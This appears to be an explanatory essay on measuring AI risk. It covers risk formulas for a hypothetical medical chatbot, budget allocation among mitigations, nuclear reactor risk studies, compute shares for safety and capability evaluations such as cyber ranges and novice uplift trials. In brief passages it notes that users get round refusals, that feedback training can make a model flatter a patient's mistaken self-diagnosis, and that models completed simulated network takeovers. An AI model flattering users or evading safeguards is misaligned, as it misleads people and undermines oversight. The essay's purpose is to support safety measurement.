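# Why AI risk measurement is needed to prioritise safety mitigations and verify their efficacy

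## What does it mean to measure the risk of an AI system?

Measuring the risk of an AI system means estimating how likely it is to cause harm, how bad that harm would be, and how much safeguards reduce either one. Evaluators test models, attack their safeguards, study how customers use the models, and model how an accident or a crime would unfold. Developers need the results because they can think of far more safeguards than they have the staff, computing power and time to build, and because a safeguard that seems sensible may do very little. Most of the vocabulary comes from product safety, which has long dealt with medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants.

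*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 researchers and officials, uses "AI model" for the program that turns inputs into outputs and "AI system" for the application people use, which combines one or more models with components such as an interface and content filters. For example, a patient who asks a public medical chatbot a question is using an AI system. Many tests cover only the model, and their results do not automatically hold for the system.

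### Risk and the words around it

The international standards guide *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), better known as Guide 51, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. The probability of harm depends on people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once the event has happened.

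For the chatbot, the hazard might be a wrong drug dose. Suppose (all the figures for this chatbot are invented) that people ask it 200,000 questions about doses in a year and that 1% of its answers contain a dangerous dose. In 98% of those cases a pharmacist, a relative or the leaflet in the box puts the mistake right. The expected harm is then

200,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 40 injuries a year.

With several hazards, the developer works out a figure for each and adds them up:

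R = Σ (n × p × q × s)

Here n is the number of exposures a year, p the probability that an exposure leads to a hazardous event, q the probability that nobody averts the harm, and s the severity of that harm. The "combination" in Guide 51 can be a product like this one, but it can also be a grid of likelihood against severity, or a verbal grade. A single product can't distinguish forty mild injuries every year from a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of 40,000 such injuries, because both have the same expected value, though few people would treat them alike.

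Some of the 40 injuries would have happened without the chatbot. The same people would have searched the web, asked a friend or guessed, and perhaps 25 of them would have come to harm. That 25 is the *baseline risk*, and the difference of 15 is the *uplift* in expected harm. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar measure, "marginal risk", which counts only what a new model adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. Some companies use it to state how much risk they will accept. The result depends heavily on the comparison. This chatbot adds harm compared with a world without medical chatbots, but almost none compared with an equally unsafe rival.

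Giving wrong doses is a matter of *propensity*, which is how often a model behaves harmfully under given conditions. The rate is specific to those conditions. A model that gives a dangerous dose in 1% of English answers may do so more often in a language with little training text, where language models tend to be less safe and less competent. A *harmful capability* is something the model can do that could contribute to serious harm, whether or not it normally does it. The medical chatbot may contain enough knowledge to help someone plan a poisoning, even if it has refused every such request so far.

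A *mitigation* is any action that lowers the probability or severity of a harm. A simple example is training pharmacists to ask customers where they got their dose. A *safeguard* is a mitigation that the developer builds into the product to limit misuse. For example, the developer might train the model to refuse requests about poisoning, or add a classifier (a second, smaller program that sorts text into harmful and harmless) to block them. The *residual risk* is the risk that remains once the mitigations are in place.

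### Capability, the effect of a mitigation, and remaining risk

People often treat a measurement of one of these as a measurement of another. Suppose the developer adds a check that compares every dose in an answer with an official drug table and blocks answers that do not match. In testing, the check blocks 90% of dangerous answers.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about doses in a year | 200,000 | 200,000 |
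| Dangerous answers that reach users | 2,000 | 200 |
| Share of those that end in injury | 2% | 10% |
| Injuries a year | 40 | 20 |
| Injuries a year if the chatbot did not exist | 25 | 25 |

The check removes 90% of the dangerous answers but only halves the injuries, from 40 a year to 20. Someone who knew only the test result would expect a fall to 4. Injuries fall less than that because the errors the check misses are the plausible-looking ones, which pharmacists and relatives also miss. The residual risk of 20 injuries a year is below the baseline. The model's capability is unchanged, so if a fault switches the check off, the risk returns to 40.

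The risk from a model's capabilities depends on who would use them and what else those people lack, so a high capability score does not by itself mean high risk. For example, a model that can list every lethal drug interaction may only be repeating what is in a pharmacology textbook. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers still rely mostly on capability tests when they analyse risk, and warn that such tests cannot express risk on their own. Considerable risk can also remain after a large percentage reduction, since cutting 4,000 injuries by 90% leaves 400. Developers need to know how much harm each mitigation would remove for its cost when deciding what to build first, and how much harm would remain when deciding whether to release.

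### The risk management cycle

ISO/IEC set out a procedure that applies fairly easily to the chatbot. The developer identifies the likely users, including vulnerable ones such as a confused elderly patient, and anyone else the product affects. It describes the intended use and the "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as someone asking what dose of a drug would be fatal. It then lists the hazards at each stage of the product's life, estimates the risk from each, and judges whether that risk is tolerable. If it is not, the developer reduces the risk and reassesses it until it is tolerable.

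Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. It defines safety as freedom from risk above that level, so a safe product still has some risk. Measurement can show that the chatbot injures 20 people a year, but somebody has to decide whether that is tolerable, preferably before the result comes in.

ISO 31000, the general standard for managing risk in organisations, covers more ground. ISO (2018) counts effects that are positive, negative or both, so a missed business opportunity falls under it as well as an injury. Ziosi and colleagues borrow its sequence of steps but keep Guide 51's focus on harm, which is the more useful combination for AI safety. The steps run as follows:

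- **Plan:** set the scope, the objectives and the criteria for acceptable risk.
- **Identify:** find the sources of risk, the events they could lead to, the existing controls and the consequences.
- **Analyse:** estimate likelihood and severity.
- **Evaluate:** compare the estimate with the criteria and decide whether the risk is acceptable.
- **Mitigate:** reduce the risk if it is not, then analyse and evaluate again.

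Monitoring and review run alongside all of these steps, because users, uses and models change. In the standards, "risk evaluation" means comparing risks with the criteria, whereas AI researchers use "evaluation" to mean a structured test of a model or a mitigation, which in ISO's terms is mostly part of analysis. A company can therefore run hundreds of these tests without ever comparing its risks with the criteria.

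According to Song and colleagues, risk assessment exists mainly to show how severe a possible harm would be and how likely it is to happen. Developers and regulators use the results to prioritise risks and to determine whether any of them crosses a threshold that demands action. Several AI companies have published such thresholds. The Consensus separately covers checking that a finished system meets its specification, which it calls "verification". Risk assessment and verification use many of the same tests, but a developer that only assesses risk will know which problem was worst without knowing whether it has fixed it.

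### What NIST asks developers to measure and manage

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapted the cycle for AI in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and accountability, and "map" covers what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. "Measure" and "manage" directly concern choosing and checking mitigations.

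Under "measure", an organisation picks its metrics starting with the most significant risks and documents the risks that it will not or cannot measure. It regularly reassesses whether its metrics are appropriate and its existing controls work. It tests under conditions similar to those of real use, and brings in independent assessors or in-house experts who were not front-line developers of the system. Before deployment, it has to demonstrate that the residual risk is within its tolerance and that the system can fail safely, particularly when pushed beyond the limits of its knowledge. The chatbot, for example, might fail safely by sending the patient to a pharmacist when a drug is missing from its table. NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the companion playbook, explains that the extra effort is needed because AI has failure modes that traditional software lacks and depends on its training data.

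NIST describes "Manage" as allocating resources to the risks that the organisation has mapped and measured. The organisation first decides whether development or deployment should go ahead. It then ranks the risks by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available, and decides whether to mitigate, transfer (to an insurer, say), avoid or accept each serious one. It also documents the residual risk to users and to the companies that buy the system, and keeps a way to switch the system off.

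NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance and largely choose its own metrics, so two companies could both follow the framework faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same chatbot. A company that follows it cannot, however, claim that a control works without having checked. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" (SI for super intelligence), which has the same four functions.

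### The loop in ordinary product work

A small team could measure risk using the routine in Microsoft's *Measure potential harms*, a short lesson for people who build products on generative AI. The team starts from a prioritised list of harmful outputs. For each one, it writes varied prompts likely to produce that output, submits them to the system, and sorts the answers by strict criteria fixed in advance. The result is a baseline in the sense of a starting measurement, which is different from baseline risk. The team then changes the system, measures it again, and compares the results with that baseline.

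Applied to the chatbot, the routine might begin with 1,000 questions about doses, of which ten draw a dangerous answer. The team then adds the drug-table check, asks the same 1,000 questions and counts again. It has to set its criteria for "dangerous" before the first count, because the two counts are not comparable if the criteria change in between. Microsoft advises testing a small set of prompts by hand first, to find out whether the criteria give consistent results, and only then automating the process, perhaps with a classifier as the judge. Some manual testing should continue afterwards, because the automated judge can also make mistakes. Because the routine counts bad answers rather than injured patients, it measures propensity before and after a mitigation. Estimating risk also requires the other terms in the formula, which are how many people ask and how many of the errors somebody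 catches.

### Where mitigations act

Ziosi and colleagues sort mitigations by the level at which they act.

A developer can keep the *training data* free of texts that explain how to make poisons, so that the model never learns how. Early evidence suggests this can work for complex technical knowledge, but it has worked less well for simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

At the level of the *model*, the developer can train the chatbot to refuse to help with an overdose. This training usually relies on human or AI feedback, and a model trained to win approval may also learn to agree with a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis. Determined users can also often get around refusals.

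The drug-table check and conversation monitoring both act on the *surrounding system*. Monitoring mainly detects problems, and lowers risk only if someone responds in time. A filter can err by letting a dangerous answer through or by blocking a nurse's legitimate question.

At the level of *society*, the developer helps others defend themselves, for example by telling poison centres which errors its chatbot tends to make.

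Safety engineers traditionally rank safety measures before testing any particular product. They put inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and warnings and instructions last, because a guard can fail and a user can ignore a label. This ranking applies only roughly to AI. Filtering training data resembles inherently safe design, but its record is uneven, so a developer cannot assume it will work better than a good filter on the finished product. Developers therefore have to measure how well each mitigation works against each hazard before ranking them.

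### Who does the measuring

Developers do most AI risk measurement. They have the model, the usage records and versions that nobody outside the company has seen. But they also have a product to sell, and NIST recommends independent review partly to counter internal bias and conflicts of interest.

Governments have built their own capacity to measure AI risk. Staff from the AI institutes of Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore contributed to the Singapore Consensus. In the United States, Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported in July that a NIST programme will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) requested public comment on draft guidance for measuring uplift.

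Independent evaluators, such as the research organisations METR and Apollo Research, can find things that a company's own testers miss, but they often work with limited access. Fuller access improves the test but raises the risk that model secrets or dangerous information leak, so Song and colleagues want secure infrastructure for third-party audits. Evaluators are also less independent if they rely on the goodwill of the company they examine. They mostly supply evidence, and the developer still makes the decision. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

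## What does measurement add to the choice of safety work?

A developer with $5m for safety cannot fund most of a list of mitigations that would cost $50m. Its best choice is the set that removes the most expected harm for the money. To find that set, it needs to estimate each mitigation's cost, the size of the risk it acts on, and the fraction of that risk it removes. Estimating the size of the risk requires a model of how the harm could come about, and estimating the fraction removed requires a test of the mitigation.

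Real lists of mitigations are very long. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, a public database, holds 2,206 mitigations from 47 frameworks that appeared between 2018 and 2026. It records what people have proposed, but not which organisations use a mitigation or how well it works. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version with 831 entries from 13 documents. The entries ranged from whistleblower protection to the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Four of the 13 documents did not link their mitigations to any particular risk, so a reader could not begin to make the first of the two estimates.

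### The allocation rule

If no two of the chosen mitigations act on the same harm, the developer's problem is to

maximise Σ (R × f), subject to Σ c ≤ B

Here R is the expected harm per year that a mitigation acts on, f the fraction it removes, c its cost and B the budget. The sums run over the mitigations in the chosen set. In the following invented example, harm A costs society $40m a year, harm B $10m and harm C $2m. (Putting harm in money makes different harms comparable, but somebody has to decide what an injury or a death is worth.)

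| Mitigation | Acts on | Fraction removed | Harm removed a year | Cost | Harm removed per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | A ($40m) | 30% | $12m | $3m | $4.00 |
| M2 | B ($10m) | 90% | $9m | $1m | $9.00 |
| M3 | C ($2m) | 95% | $1.9m | $1m | $1.90 |
| M4 | A ($40m) | 50% | $20m | $4m | $5.00 |

With $5m, the developer should buy M2 and M4, which together save $29m a year. A developer that looked only at test results would start with M3 and M2, which have the best percentages, and spend the remaining $3m on M1, saving $22.9m a year. M3 has the best test result but does the least good, because there is so little of harm C to remove.

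The estimates don't have to be very precise. M2 and M4 remain the better set as long as harm A costs more than $9.5m a year, so they would still be the right choice even if the $40m estimate were four times too high.

### What a test is worth

Now suppose nobody has tested M4, and the developer thinks it equally likely to remove 50% of harm A or only 10%. On average it would remove 30%, or $12m. M1 removes the same amount and costs $1m less. M2 and M4 together are now expected to save $21m, while M1, M2 and M3 together still save $22.9m, so without a test the developer should buy those three.

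With a perfect test, the developer would know which M4 it has before spending the money. Half the time the result would be good, and the developer would buy M2 and M4 and save $29m. Otherwise it would buy the other set and save $22.9m. The average is $25.95m, so the test raises the expected saving by $3.05m. Decision analysts call this increase the expected value of perfect information, and it is the most the developer should pay for any test of M4.

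Real tests are sometimes wrong. If the test is right 80% of the time, its value falls to $1.45m. Below about 62%, it is worth nothing, because M4 would look like the worse purchase even after a good result, so the developer would buy the same mitigations whatever the test showed.

A test of M3 also has no value for this choice, however accurate it is. Even if M3 turned out to be useless, M1 and M2 would together save $21m, as much as the developer can expect from M2 and M4. A measurement has decision value only if one of its possible results would change the choice. It may still be useful for other purposes, such as satisfying a regulator.

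The $3.05m assumes that the money for the test comes from outside the $5m budget. Each set of mitigations uses the whole budget. If the developer took $500,000 out of it for the test, it could afford neither set, and the best it could do with the rest would be M1 and M2, for $21m, which is worse than not testing. A developer that expects to need a test should therefore pay for it before fixing the budget for mitigations, or keep some money back.

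### Mitigations that overlap or fail together

The rule above breaks down once two mitigations act on the same harm. With $8m, the developer could buy M1, M2 and M4. Adding up the table gives a saving of $41m, but that counts part of harm A twice. If M1 and M4 work independently, M1 can remove only 30% of what M4 leaves behind, and the fraction they remove together is

1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.5) = 65%,

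which brings the total saving to $35m. If M1 stops only attacks that M4 would have stopped anyway, it adds nothing and the total is $29m. In that case the developer should buy M3 instead of M1 and save $30.9m, although M3 has the worst ratio of benefit to cost in the table. M1 is worth $12m on its own and anything from nothing to $12m alongside M4, so no single score for it can be right.

Some mitigations are worth more together than apart. A system that detects misuse and the staff who respond to its alerts each do little without the other, so a developer that scored them separately might well reject both.

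Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of harmful requests get past both. If the same trick works on both filters, up to 10% get through, and the second filter may add nothing. Testing each filter separately can't distinguish these cases, so the developer has to attack both together.

Ranking is nevertheless the usual method. Ziosi and colleagues list ranking risk-reduction efforts among the traditional uses of risk management. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, argues that scoring projects and working down the list generally gives poor results when their benefits are uncertain and correlated. He finds this problem in systems for homeland security, environmental risk, software vulnerabilities and business risk. Suppose three projects each have an even chance of saving $10m. Two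 succeed or fail together because they depend on the same untested assumption, and the third is independent. A buyer of the first two has a 50% chance of saving nothing. Replacing one of them with the third cuts that chance to 25% at the same expected saving, but all three projects have the same score, so a ranking gives no reason to make the switch.

Cox recommends choosing a whole portfolio of mitigations. Four mitigations make only 16 possible sets, but twenty make over a million, which is too many to test. A sensible compromise is to use a rough ranking to discard the clearly poor options, then study combinations only among mitigations that act on the same harm or share a weakness.

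### Lives lost through poor allocation

Health economists have made this kind of comparison for decades. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs, 1995) collected figures for 587 ways of preventing early death in the United States. The median cost of saving a year of life was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention, and $2.8m for controls on toxic substances.

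Tengs and John Graham, then director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, followed this up in *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996). They took the 185 measures with national data, asked experts how widely each was used, and worked out what would happen if the money went wherever it would save the most lives. They calculated that the same spending could have saved another 60,200 lives a year, or that the country could have saved as many lives as it already did for $31.1bn less.

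Tengs summarised the study in 1997 for the NCPA, an American think tank. The 185 measures cost about $21.4bn a year and saved 592,000 years of life, out of a possible 1.23 million. The potential saving was $31.1bn, more than the total cost, because some measures, such as advising pregnant women to stop smoking, save more money than they cost. The measures' cost-effectiveness had no relationship to how widely they were used. Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, yet a fifth of them went without it. A rule on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4m per year of life saved and was fully in force.

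Tengs also compared four ways of spending the same $210m on ten of these measures:

| How the money is spent | Years of life saved |
|---|---|
| Existing pattern | 7,645 |
| Most effective measures first | 8,357 |
| Cheapest measures first | 8,367 |
| Measures that reach the most people first | 8,999 |
| Most cost-effective measures first | 9,325 |

The last rule did best, as expected, but the cruder rules achieved between two-fifths and four-fifths of the possible gain, so much of the waste in this example came from following no rule.

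The famous figure of 60,200 lives is probably too high. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, the law professor Heinzerling (2002) checked the 90 environmental measures in the 1996 study and found that the Environmental Protection Agency had never put 79 of them into effect. Tengs testified that the study assumed zero use for only 20 of its 185 measures. Tengs and Graham therefore counted spending on at least 59 rules that never took effect as money that could be moved to other measures. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it counted the cost of safeguards it had only planned as money available for better ones.

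Heinzerling also objects that the study counts only deaths, leaving out injuries and damage to nature, and that it rests on disputed judgements about whose lives to save. These are serious objections to ranking government programmes this way. They do much less to weaken the finding that the cost of saving a year of life varies enormously, since that cost differs by a factor of more than 20,000 between sickle cell screening and the phosphorus rule.

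### Ranking the causes of reactor accidents

Tengs and Graham could draw on records of deaths, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) had no such records, because no commercial nuclear plant in the United States had yet released a significant amount of radioactivity in an accident. Norman Rasmussen of MIT led the study, which took three years and cost about $4m.

His team broke each possible accident into steps. An *event tree* starts from an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. A *fault tree* then works backwards from the failure of one system to the pumps, valves and human errors that could cause it. Engineers had failure rates for the parts, so they could estimate the probability of an accident that had never happened.

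The team estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year and found two main routes to one. In the first, a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks and the emergency cooling fails. In the second, a "transient" such as a power cut forces the reactor to shut down, and then either the shutdown or the removal of the remaining heat fails. The bursting of the main steel vessel, though frightening, was so unlikely that it added nothing to the overall risk. Small pipe breaks contributed more to the chance of a core melt than large ones in pressurised-water reactors, while transients dominated in boiling-water reactors.

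This ranking was useful because regulators had built many of their rules around the sudden break of a large pipe. Researchers were slow to act on it. According to a later NRC report, they shifted their interest from large breaks to small ones with the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, more than three years after the study came out. In that accident, cooling water escaped through a valve that had stuck open.

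The study gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) reviewed the study for the regulator. Harold Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television programme *Nuclear Reactors* that his group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure that it had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, has quoted a January 1979 statement in which the Commission said it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. In the same month, the Commission backed wider use of the study's method in its decisions (NRC, 1979).

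Those two positions are compatible. If a study underestimates every probability by the same factor, its total is wrong but it still ranks the causes correctly. The ranking is in doubt only when the errors vary between causes by more than the gaps between the causes' estimates. A later NRC study gave the frequency of core damage as a probability distribution, so readers can see whether two causes are far enough apart to rank.

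### Importance measures

Nuclear engineers use *importance measures* to turn such a study into a list of things to fix. They calculate the total risk R, then recalculate it on the assumption that one component never fails (R₀) and again on the assumption that it always fails (R₁). Three of the common measures are:

- **Fussell–Vesely importance**, (R − R₀) / R: the share of the risk that would disappear if the component were perfect.
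- **Risk reduction worth**, R / R₀: the same information as a ratio.
- **Risk achievement worth**, R₁ / R: how many times larger the risk would be without the component.

A hypothetical reactor has two routes to a core melt. In the first, a small pipe breaks (once in 250 years) and the emergency pump then fails (one time in 100). In the second, the plant loses power (once in ten years) and the backup cooling then fails (one time in 10,000). The yearly probability of a melt is 4 in 100,000 by the first route and 1 in 100,000 by the second, or 5 in 100,000 in total.

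| | Emergency pump | Backup cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Fussell–Vesely importance | 80% | 20% |
| Risk reduction worth | 5 | 1.25 |
| Risk achievement worth | about 80 | about 2,000 |

An engineer with money for one improvement should consider the pump first, since even perfect backup cooling would remove only a fifth of the risk. But the engineer should inspect the backup cooling most often, because the plant's safety depends far more on it staying reliable. Similarly, an AI filter that already works well may have little room for improvement, yet switching it off by accident could increase risk more than losing any other safeguard.

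Importance measures leave out cost, so they cannot replace the allocation rule. They are also calculated by changing one component at a time, so they have the same problem with overlapping mitigations. The NRC devoted an appendix of the 1975 study to "common mode failures", in which several parts fail from a single cause. Today the NRC combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement and calls this "risk-informed" regulation.

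### How large should the whole safety budget be?

The analysis so far assumes a fixed safety budget. AI companies and their critics usually discuss the size of that budget as a share of computing power (compute). In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. These percentages are hard to compare because they are shares of different totals. If a company's compute doubles every six months, 20% of what it had on the day of a pledge is 5% of what it has a year later.

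*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats the question as an economics problem. A company divides its compute among research that makes AI more capable (50% at "full speed"), research that makes it safer (5%) and serving customers (45%). The paper covers an 18-month period, from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts. A regulator tries to minimise the probability of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control, while limiting the services that customers lose and the delay to new capabilities.

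Danger accumulates month by month at each level of capability, and also with every step to a higher level. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−S). If H is the danger added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H).

More safety compute brings more knowledge, with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the learning at the 5% share needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share. Doubling the share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

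In the main case, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if the company develops at full speed. Devoting a constant 14.8% of compute to safety lowers it to 58%, and customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period. For the same loss of services, the company can lower the probability to 51% by putting more than a third of its compute into safety at the start and tapering to 5% halfway up the capability scale. Early safety work reduces the risk more because the knowledge protects against all the danger still to come. It also takes fewer services away from customers, because the company has less compute at the start and its models are weaker.

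Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% probability at full speed, and it falls to 14%. The safety work removes about 49% of H in both cases. The results differ because the work acts on risks of different sizes, and the size of the risk is the first of the two estimates in the allocation rule.

As the sacrifice grows, each further increase reduces the probability of catastrophe by less. The table gives this probability under the best schedules he found. The last two columns also allow cuts to capability research, and they differ in whether customers can use the compute that this research frees once the period is over.

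| Services that customers give up | Customers alone pay | Research may pay too, freed compute usable | Research may pay too, freed compute not usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

Whether capability research gives up compute hardly matters at the smallest sacrifice, but it matters a great deal at the largest. For a small further increase in safety compute at the 11.5% level, Gan finds that taking compute from customers sacrifices less if they can use more than 63.5% of all compute once the period is over. Otherwise, taking it from capability research sacrifices less. Taking it from research also sacrifices less whenever research already uses more than about 64% of compute, however much customers can use. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending was not for paying customers.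 On those accounts, extra safety compute should come from capability research, although the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use.

None of this determines how much a regulator should spend, because the sacrifice and the probabilities are both inputs to the calculation. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut that probability to 40%. He presents the numbers as implications of those judgements, not as estimates. They can also be very sensitive to the assumptions. In one variant, the danger continues after the period ends, and a fixed rule at the 11.5% level leaves the probability of catastrophe above 99%.

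The advice on who should give up compute is more robust. The dividing line stays between about 62% and 65% when he changes how the danger builds up, and it doesn't move when full-speed risk drops from 75% to 25%. It does depend on how quickly customers' benefit from extra compute tails off. If it tails off faster than in the main case, research should give up the compute, however much customers can use.

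Gan also asks what a regulator would gain from knowing more before it commits to fixed shares. He considers 13 possibilities for how safety research works, and compares the regulator's choice in each with the choice it would make if fully informed. At the 11.5% level, with freed compute usable, the largest shortfall is 5.9 percentage points of catastrophe probability. Learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce that shortfall, but learning whether it also speeds up capability research would eliminate it, because that changes how much safety work fits within the sacrifice that customers make. Gan cautions that the exercise ignores the cost and errors of real measurements. He also leaves out cases where safety research is so unproductive that the answer on who should pay would reverse, and measuring its productivity could be very valuable in those cases.

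## How is a harmful capability measured?

To rank the risks of misuse, a developer has to know what its model would enable someone to do. Evidence of this comes in three stages. *Plausibility* is whether the model could help with a given crime, which specialists judge by going through the crime step by step. *Performance* is how well the model does on those steps in tests. *Observed use* is what people have done with the model, based on usage records and reports from victims and the police. Observed use is the most convincing evidence, but it is available only after the harm and excludes undetected misuse. Most measurement is therefore of performance, using methods that range from exams that take a few hours to trials that can take more than a year to set up and run.

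### Question benchmarks

A question benchmark works like an exam. The tester gives the model a fixed set of questions, compares its answers with a key, and reports the percentage correct, often next to the scores of human experts. Running an existing benchmark on a new model costs little.

Companies have mostly used benchmarks to rule risks out. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes the usual reasoning in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. If a new model consistently scores lower in biology than a model the company has already judged safe to release, it is probably safe too. Companies could also once argue that their models did worse than experts, but METR (2026) explains in an essay on biology trials that this argument mostly no longer holds. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

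A high score does not show whether an untrained person could get the same answers from the model, notice the wrong ones and carry out the rest by hand.

### Agent tasks

In an agent task, the model receives a goal and some tools, such as a command line, and works until it succeeds or runs out of budget. The standard format in cybersecurity is "capture the flag", in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The result is a success rate at each level of difficulty.

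Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also turns these rates into a *time horizon*. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a time horizon of 16 minutes. This figure is approximate because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The tasks also test skills one at a time, whereas a real attack requires dozens of steps in sequence.

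### Expert probing

Specialists can also question the model freely, follow up on whatever looks dangerous and judge the answers. Google, for example, had experts assess two of its models' answers to 50 hostile questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Expert probing produces written findings and sometimes ratings. It can uncover a danger that no test designer had thought of, and one clear example shows that the model has a capability. Finding no example is much weaker evidence that the capability is absent, because the experts may have asked the wrong questions.

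Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that such exercises usually end once the model has produced something harmful, without anyone checking whether a user could act on it or could have found it with a search engine. Experts are also poor stand-ins for novices, because they know what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong.

### Simulated attacks

A cyber range is a practice network on which a model attempts a whole attack. AISI built one called "The Last Ones", which imitates a small company's network. A complete takeover takes 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the takeover, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next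 best model.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%. The average number of steps is more informative because failed attempts count towards it too.

The network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but could not tell from this test whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A harder range called Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The newer models therefore did more than follow an attack route designed by the range's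 builders.

### Trials with people

All the methods so far measure the model. A controlled trial measures what people achieve with it. Researchers assign participants at random to work with the model or with only the internet, so that the two groups differ, apart from chance, only in their access to it. Vaccaro and colleagues express the result as a ratio:

U = performance with the model / performance without it

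A U of 1 means that people succeed equally often with and without the model. Because U doesn't show how many more people succeed, a trial should also report the difference between the two success rates. A rise from 1% to 5% gives a U of 5 but adds only four successes per hundred people, while a rise from 40% to 80% gives a U of 2 and adds forty. If people succeed only with the model, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people a wholly new ability. They also want researchers to test the model alone, to find out whether its users add anything.

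Two studies of novices in biology, both published in February 2026, seem at first to disagree.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems done at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The results for the written and multiple-choice problems come from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without the models.

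*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to use either leading models and the internet, or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, they worked without guidance on harmless tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

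| Outcome | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Typical task, estimated afterwards from pooled data | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Neither difference in success rates was statistically significant. But the group with models got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, so the models probably helped somewhat.

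The studies are consistent if the models were much better at supplying answers than at teaching people to work with their hands. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis by Carter Musheno for the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a third result that agrees with the computer study: non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol. The share of people who succeed rises by less than the odds do. If 20% could write a protocol unaided, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54%, or 2.7 times as many people.

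### When a trial finds nothing

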